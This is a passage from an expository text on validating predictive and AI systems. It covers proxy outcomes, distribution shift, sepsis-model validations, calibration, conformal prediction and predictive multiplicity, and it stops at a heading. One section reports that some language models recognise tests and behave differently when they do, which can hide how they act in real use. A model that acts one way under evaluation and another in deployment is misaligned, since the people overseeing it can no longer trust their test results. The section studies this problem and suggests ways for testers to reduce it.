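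Mukundan and colleagues recommend that the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, including from its guidance to managers, and hold off on automatic rejection until it has evidence about the full range of applicants and the effects of the policy. They add that interviews or work samples would also need validation if the employer used them instead of the score.

### When the output measures something else

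American hospitals made a similar mistake with real patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial system that selects patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling others above the 55th. The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, but the system predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

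Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients with the same score averaged 3.8. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, so a forecast of spending understated their needs. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that more of Black patients' costs came from urgent care, such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

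A bigger test against spending records would not have revealed the problem, because the system predicted spending reasonably well. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a different measure, the number of chronic conditions. That measure is also flawed, because people who rarely see a doctor receive few diagnoses. But this would hide illness among patients with less access to care, so the true gap may have been wider.

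Even a perfect measure of need would not have shown whom the programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most. However, some very ill patients may gain much less from an extra nurse than some patients with fewer conditions, and only evidence about the programme's effects could show this.

Criminal courts face the same difficulty with reoffending. Nobody observes it directly, so developers often train models to predict rearrest instead. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) cite research that found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that racial groups commit at similar rates. A model could therefore predict arrests accurately but still be poor at predicting who commits crimes.

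Evaluators can check a stand-in by comparing it with another measure of the same thing. Coston and colleagues describe a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Its evaluators found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later, and argued from this that removal was a reasonable stand-in for harm. This is better evidence than agreement with other welfare records, because doctors recorded the injuries independently of the agency's decisions. It is still indirect, because hospital records don't include neglect that causes no injury, and two measures can agree because they share a fault.

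### What an association supports

A model can measure the right thing and still mislead people about why it varies. Mukundan and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses admission test scores to predict how well students will do. Suppose performance $Y$ depends on both the test score $X_1$ and the quality of the student's earlier schooling $X_2$:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon$$

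Here $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else and averages zero at every combination of score and schooling. If the university has no data on schooling and fits a straight line to test scores alone, the slope it finds is

$$b_1 = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)}$$

The fraction is the average difference in schooling between students whose scores differ by one point. Suppose that one extra point on the test is associated with 0.5 more points of university performance among students with equal schooling, that one extra point of schooling quality is associated with 0.4 more among students with equal scores, and that students who score one point higher had schooling that was half a point better on average. The university then finds a slope of $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.

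That slope gives the best straight-line forecast the university can make from scores alone. But differences in schooling account for 0.2 of it, so treating the whole slope as the contribution of what the test measures overstates that contribution by 40%. The error matters most for a student from a poor school. Her low score may reflect how little chance she has had to learn, and if the university reads it as a limited capacity to learn, it may refuse her a place where she would have shown that she could learn more.

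Adding more variables doesn't always help. Suppose a university admits anyone who is a strong student or a strong athlete, and the two talents are unrelated among applicants. Among the admitted students they will be negatively related, because anyone weak in one had to be strong in the other. An analyst who looks only at admitted students could conclude that sport harms academic work. In a 2020 Nature commentary on causal models and fairness, Kusner and Loftus advise checking how much a causal claim would change if its assumptions were relaxed.

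Some uses of a prediction don't need a causal explanation. A doctor can use a fever to diagnose an infection, even though the fever is an effect of the infection, not its cause. The screening clinic likewise needs only a reliable connection between the scan and the disease.

### New patients and new places

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases or conditions in a test and those in real use. It can undermine a decision even if the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a specialist hospital uses the screening system on 10,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease instead of 2%. The system detects 1,800 of the 2,000 ill patients and clears 7,600 of the 8,000 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value rises from 26.9% to 81.8%, but 200 of the 7,800 cleared patients are ill. That is one in 39 instead of one in 467, so sending all cleared patients home may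 no longer be justified.

The error rates can change too. If the original clinic bought a new scanner and sensitivity fell to 70%, the system would miss 60 of the 200 ill people, and a cleared person's risk of being ill would be one in 156. The system may give no warning. Mukundan and colleagues cite evidence that models' uncertainty estimates can become unreliable under distribution shift.

A warning system for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, had trouble with all three links. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released the first version in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Wong, Otles and colleagues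 then tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The patients had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

The usual summary of such a test is the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues found a value of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported, for a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using.

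The move to a new hospital and later years was only part of the explanation, because the two teams had also tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can look good at predicting sepsis when it is partly reproducing the doctor's suspicion. Results from other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

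Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals could adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the score threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

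| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. Its area under the curve was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests, so this part of the company's evidence carried over. The figures that determine how a hospital should use the alerts varied much more between hospitals. Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have missed more than 40% if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. Michigan also had to check nearly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, while Oregon had to check about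 four.

The hospitals treated different kinds of patients. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse at the two specialist centres, where sepsis more often developed later during a complicated stay. A hospital could not learn from a national average which of these patterns it would see.

The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of all cases there. The positive predictive value also depends on the period an alert is meant to cover. Staff had to evaluate four to eight alerts to find one case over a whole hospital stay, but 24 to 69 to find one that would develop within the next four hours.

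### Why validation has to be repeated

*There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model's performance should be expected to vary, because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure and record illness differently, and both patients and practices change over time. One good study therefore shows how the model performed at one place and time, but doesn't make it permanently validated.

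The argument leaves room for relying on a model, although the title, read literally, could seem to rule that out. Under this argument, anyone who calls a model validated must say for which claim, patients, setting and version. Results from elsewhere are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence when the conditions are similar and the results are consistent across several sites. A hospital can treat them as a Bayesian prior and give them less weight the more its own patients differ from those studied.

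Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital also test the sepsis model locally. The differences in their table are a good reason to do so, since a hospital that didn't would not know what threshold to set or how many false alerts to expect. But local testing is limited by the number of ill patients. Even giving a definitive test to all 10,000 people at the screening clinic would find only 200, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

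The clinic would find it easier to check flags than clearances, because flagged patients have the follow-up test anyway. Staff can see whether about 27% of them are ill. If that share fell to 10%, staff would know that the earlier results no longer applied, but not whether fewer ill people were coming in or the system was wrongly flagging more healthy ones. Even if the share stayed stable, they would have to follow up some cleared patients too to learn about missed cases.

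When staff act on a system's output, they can change the data used to judge it. In the sepsis study, a case counted as sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted them to do both could help create the case that made it look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the hospitals introduced the new model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, with no alerts to staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Silent testing is easier before a hospital adopts its first system.

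### Trials of people using a system

A system's accuracy doesn't show how well people will do with its help. Mukundan and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, which gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Some participants used a large language model, an AI system that generates text, while a control group used whatever resources they normally would. The people with a language model were worse than the controls at identifying the relevant conditions, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do next.

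The same models had done well when researchers tested them alone. In conversation, users left out information, models misinterpreted users' messages, and users didn't always follow good recommendations. A test that supplies a complete description of the case misses all of these problems, so a high score on medical questions is not enough to justify a claim that patients will benefit. The result doesn't show that chatbots always make people worse at this task, since participants worked from invented scenarios rather than their own symptoms, and later models may ask better questions.

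The strength of Bean's study is that it assigned people to groups at random. If people had chosen for themselves, those who picked a chatbot might have differed in education or confidence, and those differences could have explained their results. With random assignment, such differences arise only by chance, and a large enough trial can account for them. A randomized trial can therefore provide the comparison needed to choose the "best" policy, even if no one understands how the model works inside.

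A trial can still measure the wrong outcome. Mukundan and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did better work during practice, but once they lost access they did worse than students who had never had it. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided this harm. If the trial had measured only practice, the ordinary version would have looked like a success. Likewise, a trial showing that AI-written notes save doctors time does not show that the notes are safe, because a note that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy" takes no longer to produce.

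The result also applies only to the whole arrangement that the researchers tested. If doctors with an AI system make better diagnoses than doctors without one, some of the benefit may come from doctors catching the system's errors. The trial would then provide no evidence that patients benefit when a clinic lets the system work alone.

Trial results can also change between places, because an average may combine people who benefit with people who don't. Let $z$ stand for a circumstance that affects the benefit, such as whether a specialist reviews the flags. If the benefit in each circumstance stays the same from place to place, then

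$$\text{average benefit in a new place} = \sum_z \text{benefit}(z)\times P_{\text{new}}(z)$$

where $P_{\text{new}}(z)$ is the share of people there in each circumstance. Suppose a screening system prevents ten late diagnoses per 10,000 people where a specialist reviews the flags and none elsewhere. If 70% of the people in a trial attended clinics with a specialist, the trial would find a benefit of seven per 10,000. A region where only 20% of people attend such clinics should expect two.

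The calculation is simple, but it assumes that nothing else affecting the benefit differs between the two places, which can be hard to defend. It also requires the trial to report results separately for clinics with and without a specialist. Where either condition fails, the new region needs its own trial or other evidence of benefit. The sepsis model was validated in a large study at four health systems, but that study was not designed to test whether the model reduces deaths, and the paper calls for further research on this.

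### Systems with no fixed population

The screening clinic can describe the relevant population, which is the people who come in for a scan. A general-purpose language model may receive questions about a rash, a tenancy agreement and a piece of code within the same minute, and its overall score depends on how often each kind of request appears in the test. Suppose a model answers 95% of simple questions about medicines correctly but only 60% of questions about how medicines interact. If 80% of the test questions are simple and the rest are about interactions, the model scores 88%. A pharmacist who asks about interactions 80% of the time and asks simple questions otherwise should expect 67% of the answers to be correct.

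If the pharmacist's mix of questions is known, evaluators can reweight the test results to match it. Often nobody knows the mix, and it changes during a conversation because what a user asks next depends on the model's last answer. A test with fixed questions leaves out this effect. Mukundan and colleagues point out that writing down a probability distribution over possible inputs doesn't show that real conversations will follow it. Without evidence that they will, an average benchmark score doesn't guarantee how well the model will perform in future use.

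Agents, which are AI systems that perform tasks in many steps, for instance by searching files, filling in forms or running programs, make it harder to judge whether test results carry over to real use. Each action can change what the agent encounters next, so a small early error may lead to a situation that no tester tried. The number of possible sequences of actions grows quickly with the length of the task, and there is no agreed set of cases to which the formulas for representative trials can be applied.

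An institution can make the problem manageable by narrowing the task. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise emergency records, in one language and with one software version, can have doctors check a sample of the summaries against the records. Williams and colleagues (2025) evaluated GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits this way. Mukundan and colleagues report that 42% of the summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. These results give a hospital considering this task a specific reason to require a doctor's review, but they don't establish how GPT-4 performs on other tasks, such as summarising tenancy agreements.

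For broader uses, testers can try difficult scenarios and report which ones the system handles. Draelos and colleagues (2026) put 222 medical questions from patients to four public chatbots. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Developers can use such tests to find serious failures and act on them. But the tests don't measure how often patients receive unsafe answers in ordinary use, because nobody has shown that patients ask these questions in these proportions.

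### When the evidence goes out of date

Evidence about a system can also go out of date while the system is in use. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. Under the app's rules, her application is ready if her photograph passes the checks, the form is complete and she has confirmed the draft. Her first draft meets all three conditions, so the agent has good grounds for recording the application as ready.

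Oma then edits a required field. The message that the check succeeded remains in the agent's context, the text it works from. That message is still true of the first draft but is no evidence about the second. Alglave and Cousot include a deliberately faulty component that ignores which draft the checks covered and concludes that the second draft is ready too. The agent has derived this conclusion properly if we judge only by the messages in its context.

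Their framework rejects it because the accepted facts about passport renewal and the information drawn from current sources must also both support a claim. Neither supports the claim that the second draft is ready, and neither shows that it isn't. Oma may only have corrected a spelling mistake, in which case submitting the new draft without checking it would be correct but still unjustified. Even after a fresh check, the agent would need Oma's permission to submit the draft, which is a separate claim with its own evidence.

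Alglave and Cousot also prove that a safeguard with information about only part of a situation may accept an action only if the action would be acceptable in every situation consistent with that information. If the app cannot detect whether Oma has edited the draft, it must repeat the check every time before relying on it. If it reliably records edits, it can reuse the old result whenever there have been none. Better records therefore reduce rechecking without lowering the standard of evidence.

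The framework works best where people can state the rules precisely. The app's builders have to supply the accepted facts, the meanings of messages and the rules about permission, and the framework doesn't check that these are right. Supplying them is realistic for a passport form but much harder for an agent that researches a legal question, where the main difficulty may be deciding what a document means.

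When a supplier updates a model, the model's validation study has the same weakness as Oma's readiness check. The study is still accurate about the version tested, but a clinic using the new version needs a reason to think the old result applies. For a change to the colour of a button, a quick inspection may be enough. If the supplier has retrained the model, the clinic needs new test results, because the errors may fall on different patients even if the average score stays the same. Users of a model that runs on the supplier's computers may not know it has changed unless their contract requires notice.

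People can start using a model for a new task without changing the model itself. Doctors might start using the screening system for patients who already have symptoms, or staff might begin to treat a clearance as a reason to cancel other tests. The study didn't cover either use. Because the software is the same, checking the version number alone won't show that the evidence is out of date.

### Models that behave differently in tests

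Developers and outside researchers have reported that some recent language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some of these models behave differently when they do, so a test may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Some of the evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which sometimes includes statements that the situation is probably a test. Other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers made the same task look more or less like a test and compared the results. A model "recognises" a test in this sense if its output depends on features that are common in tests and rare in use, which doesn't require awareness or an intention to deceive.

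A model that can recognise tests creates an unusually awkward form of distribution shift. Testers normally try to make the test resemble real use in the ways that matter, but here any remaining difference may matter because it could reveal the test, even an implausible name or a task that is too neatly arranged. Suppose a model produces no harmful output in 3,000 trials. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If it recognised 90% of the trials as tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 1%. The testers may not know which trials the model recognised, or how many.

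The evidence doesn't establish how often a model's recognition of a test distorts results across models and tasks. A model may recognise a test and behave no differently, and its written remarks about being tested may not influence what it does next. The risk is small for a system like the clinic's, which receives only a scan, if the test scans come from the same machines and go through the same software as scans in routine use. The risk is greater for agents, because testers often run them in artificial environments. Testers can reduce it by using tasks and records from real work, and by comparing behaviour in the test with a sample of the same version's behaviour after release.

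## From an average error rate to one person's risk

At the screening clinic, one in 467 cleared patients is ill. This rate is an average over 9,330 people, and it can be exactly right for the whole group even if every kind of patient the clinic sees has a higher or lower rate.

### Two risks behind one average

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people screened belong to a group in which the disease is as common as in everyone else but harder to see on a scan. The system clears 95% of healthy people inside and outside the group, but it detects the disease much less often in group members.

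| | Group | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 12 of 20 (60%) | 168 of 180 (93%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Ill people cleared | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Healthy people cleared | 931 | 8,379 | 9,310 |
| Risk after a clearance | 0.85% | 0.14% | 0.21% |

The last column is the same as before, but a cleared member of the group has a one-in-117 chance of being ill, about six times the risk of a cleared person outside it. The group makes up a tenth of the people screened but 40% of the missed cases.

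A system that printed "0.21%" on every clearance would still be well calibrated over all 9,330 cleared people, because its errors for the group and for everyone else cancel in the total. At that rate, about 2 of the group's 939 cleared people and 18 of the rest would be ill, but the actual numbers are 8 and 12.

A validation study of ordinary size may not show how large the difference is. If the study of 100 ill patients included 10 members of the group and the system flagged 6 of them, the exact 95% interval for sensitivity in the group would run from about 26% to 88%. A cleared member's risk could then be anywhere from 0.26% to 1.6%. The lower figure is close to the average risk the clinic already accepts, and the upper figure is about seven times that average. If the study included 100 ill members of the group and the system flagged 60, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 70%,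 but the clinic would have to screen about 50,000 people to find that many ill members.

The small study gives better evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is. Four of its ten misses were in the group. If the misses had fallen at random among the 100 patients, a group of ten would have had four or more only about 0.8% of the time. This assumes that the investigators chose the group before they saw the results. If they had compared 50 unrelated groups of this size, the chance that at least one would look this bad by luck would be about one in three.

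### One patient, many groups

If a cleared member of the group asks about her own risk, the clinic might tell her 0.85%. But she is also under 40, and the disease is rarer at her age. Suppose that 3 of the 2,000 cleared people under 40 are ill, or 0.15%. Only 60 cleared people are both under 40 and in the group, and none of them is ill, which is compatible with a risk up to about 5%. The clinic therefore has three correct statistics about people like her that give different estimates of her risk.

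A person belongs to many classes, and each class may give a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949, and Höltgen (2026) quotes him in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*.

The narrowest class that fits a patient may contain nobody else. Twenty yes-or-no questions divide people into more than a million classes, so most of the clinic's 10,000 patients would be alone in theirs. The rate of illness in a class of one is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the diagnosis is made. Using the narrowest class with enough data is a sensible rule of thumb, but someone still has to decide how much precision to give up for a closer match. Two classes of adequate size can also give different rates, as they do for this patient.

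A statistical model doesn't avoid the problem. It estimates a patient's risk from the outcomes of people it treats as similar, and different models treat different people as similar.

The same difficulty affects a common argument about fairness. Many writers hold that if a risk score is calibrated within each group, a given score means the same thing for a member of any group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that they give no argument for moving from a fact about a group to a claim about how confident anyone should be about one of its members. If the clinic printed "0.85%" for the group and "0.14%" for everyone else, it would correct an error it knew about, but it would not show that 0.85% is the right figure for a member under 40. The objection is still no reason to keep printing "0.21%", which leaves out relevant information that the clinic has.

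### Whether one person has a probability of her own

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid asks whether she or her doctors were right to treat this as her own risk. The number apparently came from the website of the testing company Myriad Genetics, which said that people with a mutation in either of two genes have risks of "up to 87%" by age 70. That describes a group, and even for the group it gives an upper limit.

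On a strict frequentist view, the 87% is a rate in the group and not a property of Jolie herself, who would either develop cancer or not.

Others hold that a single case can have an objective probability. Karl Popper considered probabilities physical properties, and David Lewis thought objective probabilities require that the future is not already fixed. Höltgen replies that even if quantum mechanics supplied such probabilities, nobody could measure enough to work them out for a coin toss, so they cannot be the ones people use. He also points to the roulette device that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took into casinos in the 1960s. It predicted the wheel better than the standard odds, which suggests that even those odds depended on what an observer could measure.

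Bayesians take a probability to be a person's degree of belief, so they can assign a probability to a single event, though two forecasters may assign different ones. As Höltgen describes Dawid's own position, a forecaster should find the odds at which he would be willing to bet, then check many such forecasts against what happened.

Höltgen proposes instead that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces the situation to a few features and then applies a rule that turns them into a number. Jolie's doctors reduced her to a woman with a certain mutation and looked up a rate. Höltgen thinks they were right to call the result her risk, provided they understood that they had constructed it and that another method could give another number. Even two actuaries who both describe John Smith as a consumptive Englishman aged 50 may get different numbers if they use different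 mortality tables.

If people construct probabilities, they need a reason to act on them, and Höltgen finds it in calibration. Let $p_i$ be the prediction for case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

so that adding up the predictions gives the number of events. Now let $u_i(1)$ and $u_i(0)$ be the value to the decision-maker of the event happening or not. If the predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with equal values, then

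$$\sum_i \big[p_i u_i(1) + (1-p_i)u_i(0)\big] = \sum_i \big[y_i u_i(1) + (1-y_i)u_i(0)\big]$$

The left side is the total the decision-maker expects, and the right side is the total she actually gets. In Höltgen's example, someone loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting caught in the rain without one. She expects to do better with the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at each stated probability, no other cut-off would have given her a smaller total loss over the whole period.

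This explains why a clinic with thousands of patients can use individual risk figures, but it helps the patient much less. She makes only one or a few decisions, and Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for on so small a set when the choice is something like a breast cancer treatment. He thinks a method's good record still gives her some reason to expect an event more strongly when the prediction is higher, and that more caution may be sensible when someone faces only a few grave decisions. A doctor and a patient could therefore accept the same figure and reasonably want to act on it differently.

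Past calibration is good evidence about the population it came from, as Höltgen shows with a standard inequality. If a method's predictions are too high by 20 percentage points on average, at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points. But this result concerns the population as a whole, so the clinic's "0.21%" would pass such a test on all cleared patients and still be wrong for the group.

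Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose a method that guarantees calibration on the sets they care about. That conclusion seems hasty, because the clinic cares about all its patients, while the woman under 40 cares about patients like her, and the clinic has records of only 60 such patients.

Whichever view is right, a risk of 0.85% can be tested only on a group, because it is compatible with any one patient being either ill or healthy. A clinic that tells a patient "about one in 117 cleared people in your group is ill" is reporting what it has evidence for, and she can then ask what else is known about people like her.

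### Guarantees on average and for each kind of person

Conformal prediction returns a range or set of answers and guarantees how often it will contain the truth. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay. Staff take 99 past patients whom the developers did not use to build the model and record how far off each prediction was. The 90th smallest error is 3 days, so for a new patient with a predicted stay of 8 days, they report a range of 5 to 11 days.

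If the new patient and the other 99 were equally likely to come in any order, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing her actual stay. This argument needs no assumption about how good the model is or how lengths of stay vary, though a bad model produces wide ranges. The argument fails if the hospital's patients change.

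The guarantee is an average in two ways. It averages over the possible sets of 99 past patients, and a hospital has only one set. For a given hospital, the share of future ranges that contain the truth will usually fall somewhere between 83% and 95%, and more past patients would narrow this spread. The guarantee also averages over future patients, which matters more here. Writing $X$ for a patient's characteristics, $Y$ for the true answer and $C(X)$ for the reported range, the method guarantees

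$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 90\%$$

when a patient would rather have

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 90\% \quad \text{for every } x$$

Statisticians call the first property marginal coverage and the second conditional coverage. Ranges that contain the truth for 45% of a group making up a tenth of patients, and for 95% of all other patients, have 90% marginal coverage, since $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the reason to want more than marginal coverage as the possibility that whole subgroups of patients may be receiving inaccurate predictions. A system that called everyone in the screening example healthy would also have at least 90% marginal coverage, because only 2% of them are ill.

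No method can guarantee conditional coverage in general without further assumptions. When patients' characteristics vary continuously, a method that achieves conditional coverage whatever the pattern in the data must give ranges of infinite average length, which are uninformative. The paper credits this exact result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

If the hospital describes patients by exact blood measurements, no two descriptions match, so its records hold at most one outcome for each. Patients within some tiny band of measurements could all stay for a year. The records almost certainly include nobody in that band, so they would look the same whether or not this were true. A guarantee that makes no assumptions has to hold in both cases, so the range must allow for a year. The same argument applies to any such band and any length of stay, so no finite range is safe.

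Most people would reasonably assume that patients with almost identical measurements have similar prospects. Under that assumption, a method can get closer to conditional coverage as the data grow. But the assumption is about patients, so the hospital has to defend it on medical grounds.

A hospital can also settle for a guarantee for groups of patients rather than for each patient. If it names the groups in advance, it can sort the errors separately within each group and guarantee 90% coverage in every one. This takes at least nine past patients per group, and with only nine, the range depends on the largest error and may be too wide to use. A clinic can likewise calibrate separately on ill and healthy people, which rules out a system that calls everyone healthy.

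Protecting groups that nobody has named requires a wider range for every patient. For example, ranges with 99% coverage overall must have at least 90% coverage in any group that makes up a tenth of patients, because even if all the failures fell in that group, they would affect only a tenth of it. Researchers have looked for guarantees between the two extremes that widen the ranges less, but *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that the difficulty persists even for relaxed targets. None of these partial guarantees holds for each individual. The woman under 40 can have one guarantee for her group and another for her age, and the two may give her different ranges.

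### When equally good models disagree

Suppose the screening clinic can buy either of two versions of its system with identical error rates. Both versions might miss the same 20 patients, or each might miss a different 20. In the second case, the results of 40 ill people would depend on which version the clinic bought, and comparing the versions' sensitivity and specificity would not reveal that dependence.

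Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models that perform equally well overall give different answers for the same person. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured it in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, using five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each kind, they trained 50 models of each of four standard neural network designs, 1,000 models in all. They trained another 500 to study the effect of model size. Within each set of 50, the models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer.

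Of the 1,000 models, 998 were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their set. But the share of images on which at least one of the 50 models in a set gave a different answer from the others ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

Both findings need careful interpretation. Lockfisch and colleagues called two models indistinguishable if their confidence intervals overlapped, which they acknowledge is a conservative test. With only 156 breast ultrasounds, the test could not distinguish a model with a 9.6% error rate from one with a 20% error rate, so some of the "equally valid" models may have been worse. They also ran a more sensitive test that compares two models image by image. In one set of abdominal CT models, this test found only 12% of the alternatives indistinguishable from the best model on the test images. That comparison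 puts the alternatives at a disadvantage, because the best of 50 scores is partly luck. When they compared the alternatives with the model they had trained first, at least half were indistinguishable from it in 18 of the 20 sets.

The 50% figure also depends on how many models the researchers trained. If each of 50 models had an independent 1% chance of differing from the majority on an image, at least one would differ on about 40% of images, but any two models would disagree on about 2%. The 2% figure probably matters more to a patient whose hospital uses one model, because it estimates the chance that a different random start would have changed her result.

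Larger models reduced the problem where they were more accurate. On retinal scans, moving from a small to a large version of one design raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy and the share with full agreement hardly changed. But 5.2% of the X-rays gained or lost full agreement, so an upgrade that barely changes these averages may still change which patients get an arbitrary answer.

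Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found a milder problem in Catalonia. Prison staff there have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases to build 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two of the systems agreed on 91% of these people.

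That is well above the worst case, which they also worked out. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, then $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about her. Disagreement is therefore greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. If $\mu$ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$, average agreement is at least

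$$1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, the formula gives an expected agreement of 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off, even though they gave very different weights to factors such as education.

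The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. All 78 systems agreed on about 70% of people, so at least one system disagreed with the others on the remaining 30% or so, well inside the range Lockfisch and colleagues found. Singh and Castillo also required every system to lower a person's score for progress in rehabilitation and to treat groups similarly. They suggest these requirements may have left less room for disagreement than in earlier studies, several of which found substantial multiplicity in American recidivism data.

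High agreement can also mean that the systems share most of their errors. If each system was wrong about 35% of people and any two disagreed about 9%, then any two were both wrong about roughly 30% of people, so most of the errors would remain whichever system the prisons chose.

Chance also affects the data used to train a model. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) point out that a lender's records show whether each past borrower repaid, but some of those borrowers could easily have had the opposite outcome. Different outcomes would have produced a different model and a different probability for today's applicant. To estimate this effect, George and colleagues fit a model, then many times use its probabilities to simulate new outcomes for the same borrowers and refit the model to those outcomes. The spread of an applicant's predictions across the refitted models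 shows how much her prediction depends on chance in past borrowers' outcomes.

The effect is larger for people with few others like them. If the true default rate is 20%, a rate estimated from 25 similar borrowers will typically be off by about 8 percentage points, and one estimated from 2,500 by less than 1. The method takes its simulated outcomes from the model being examined, which George and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. A model that gave every borrower a default probability of 0% or 100% would produce the same outcomes every time and appear perfectly stable.

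### Making models agree

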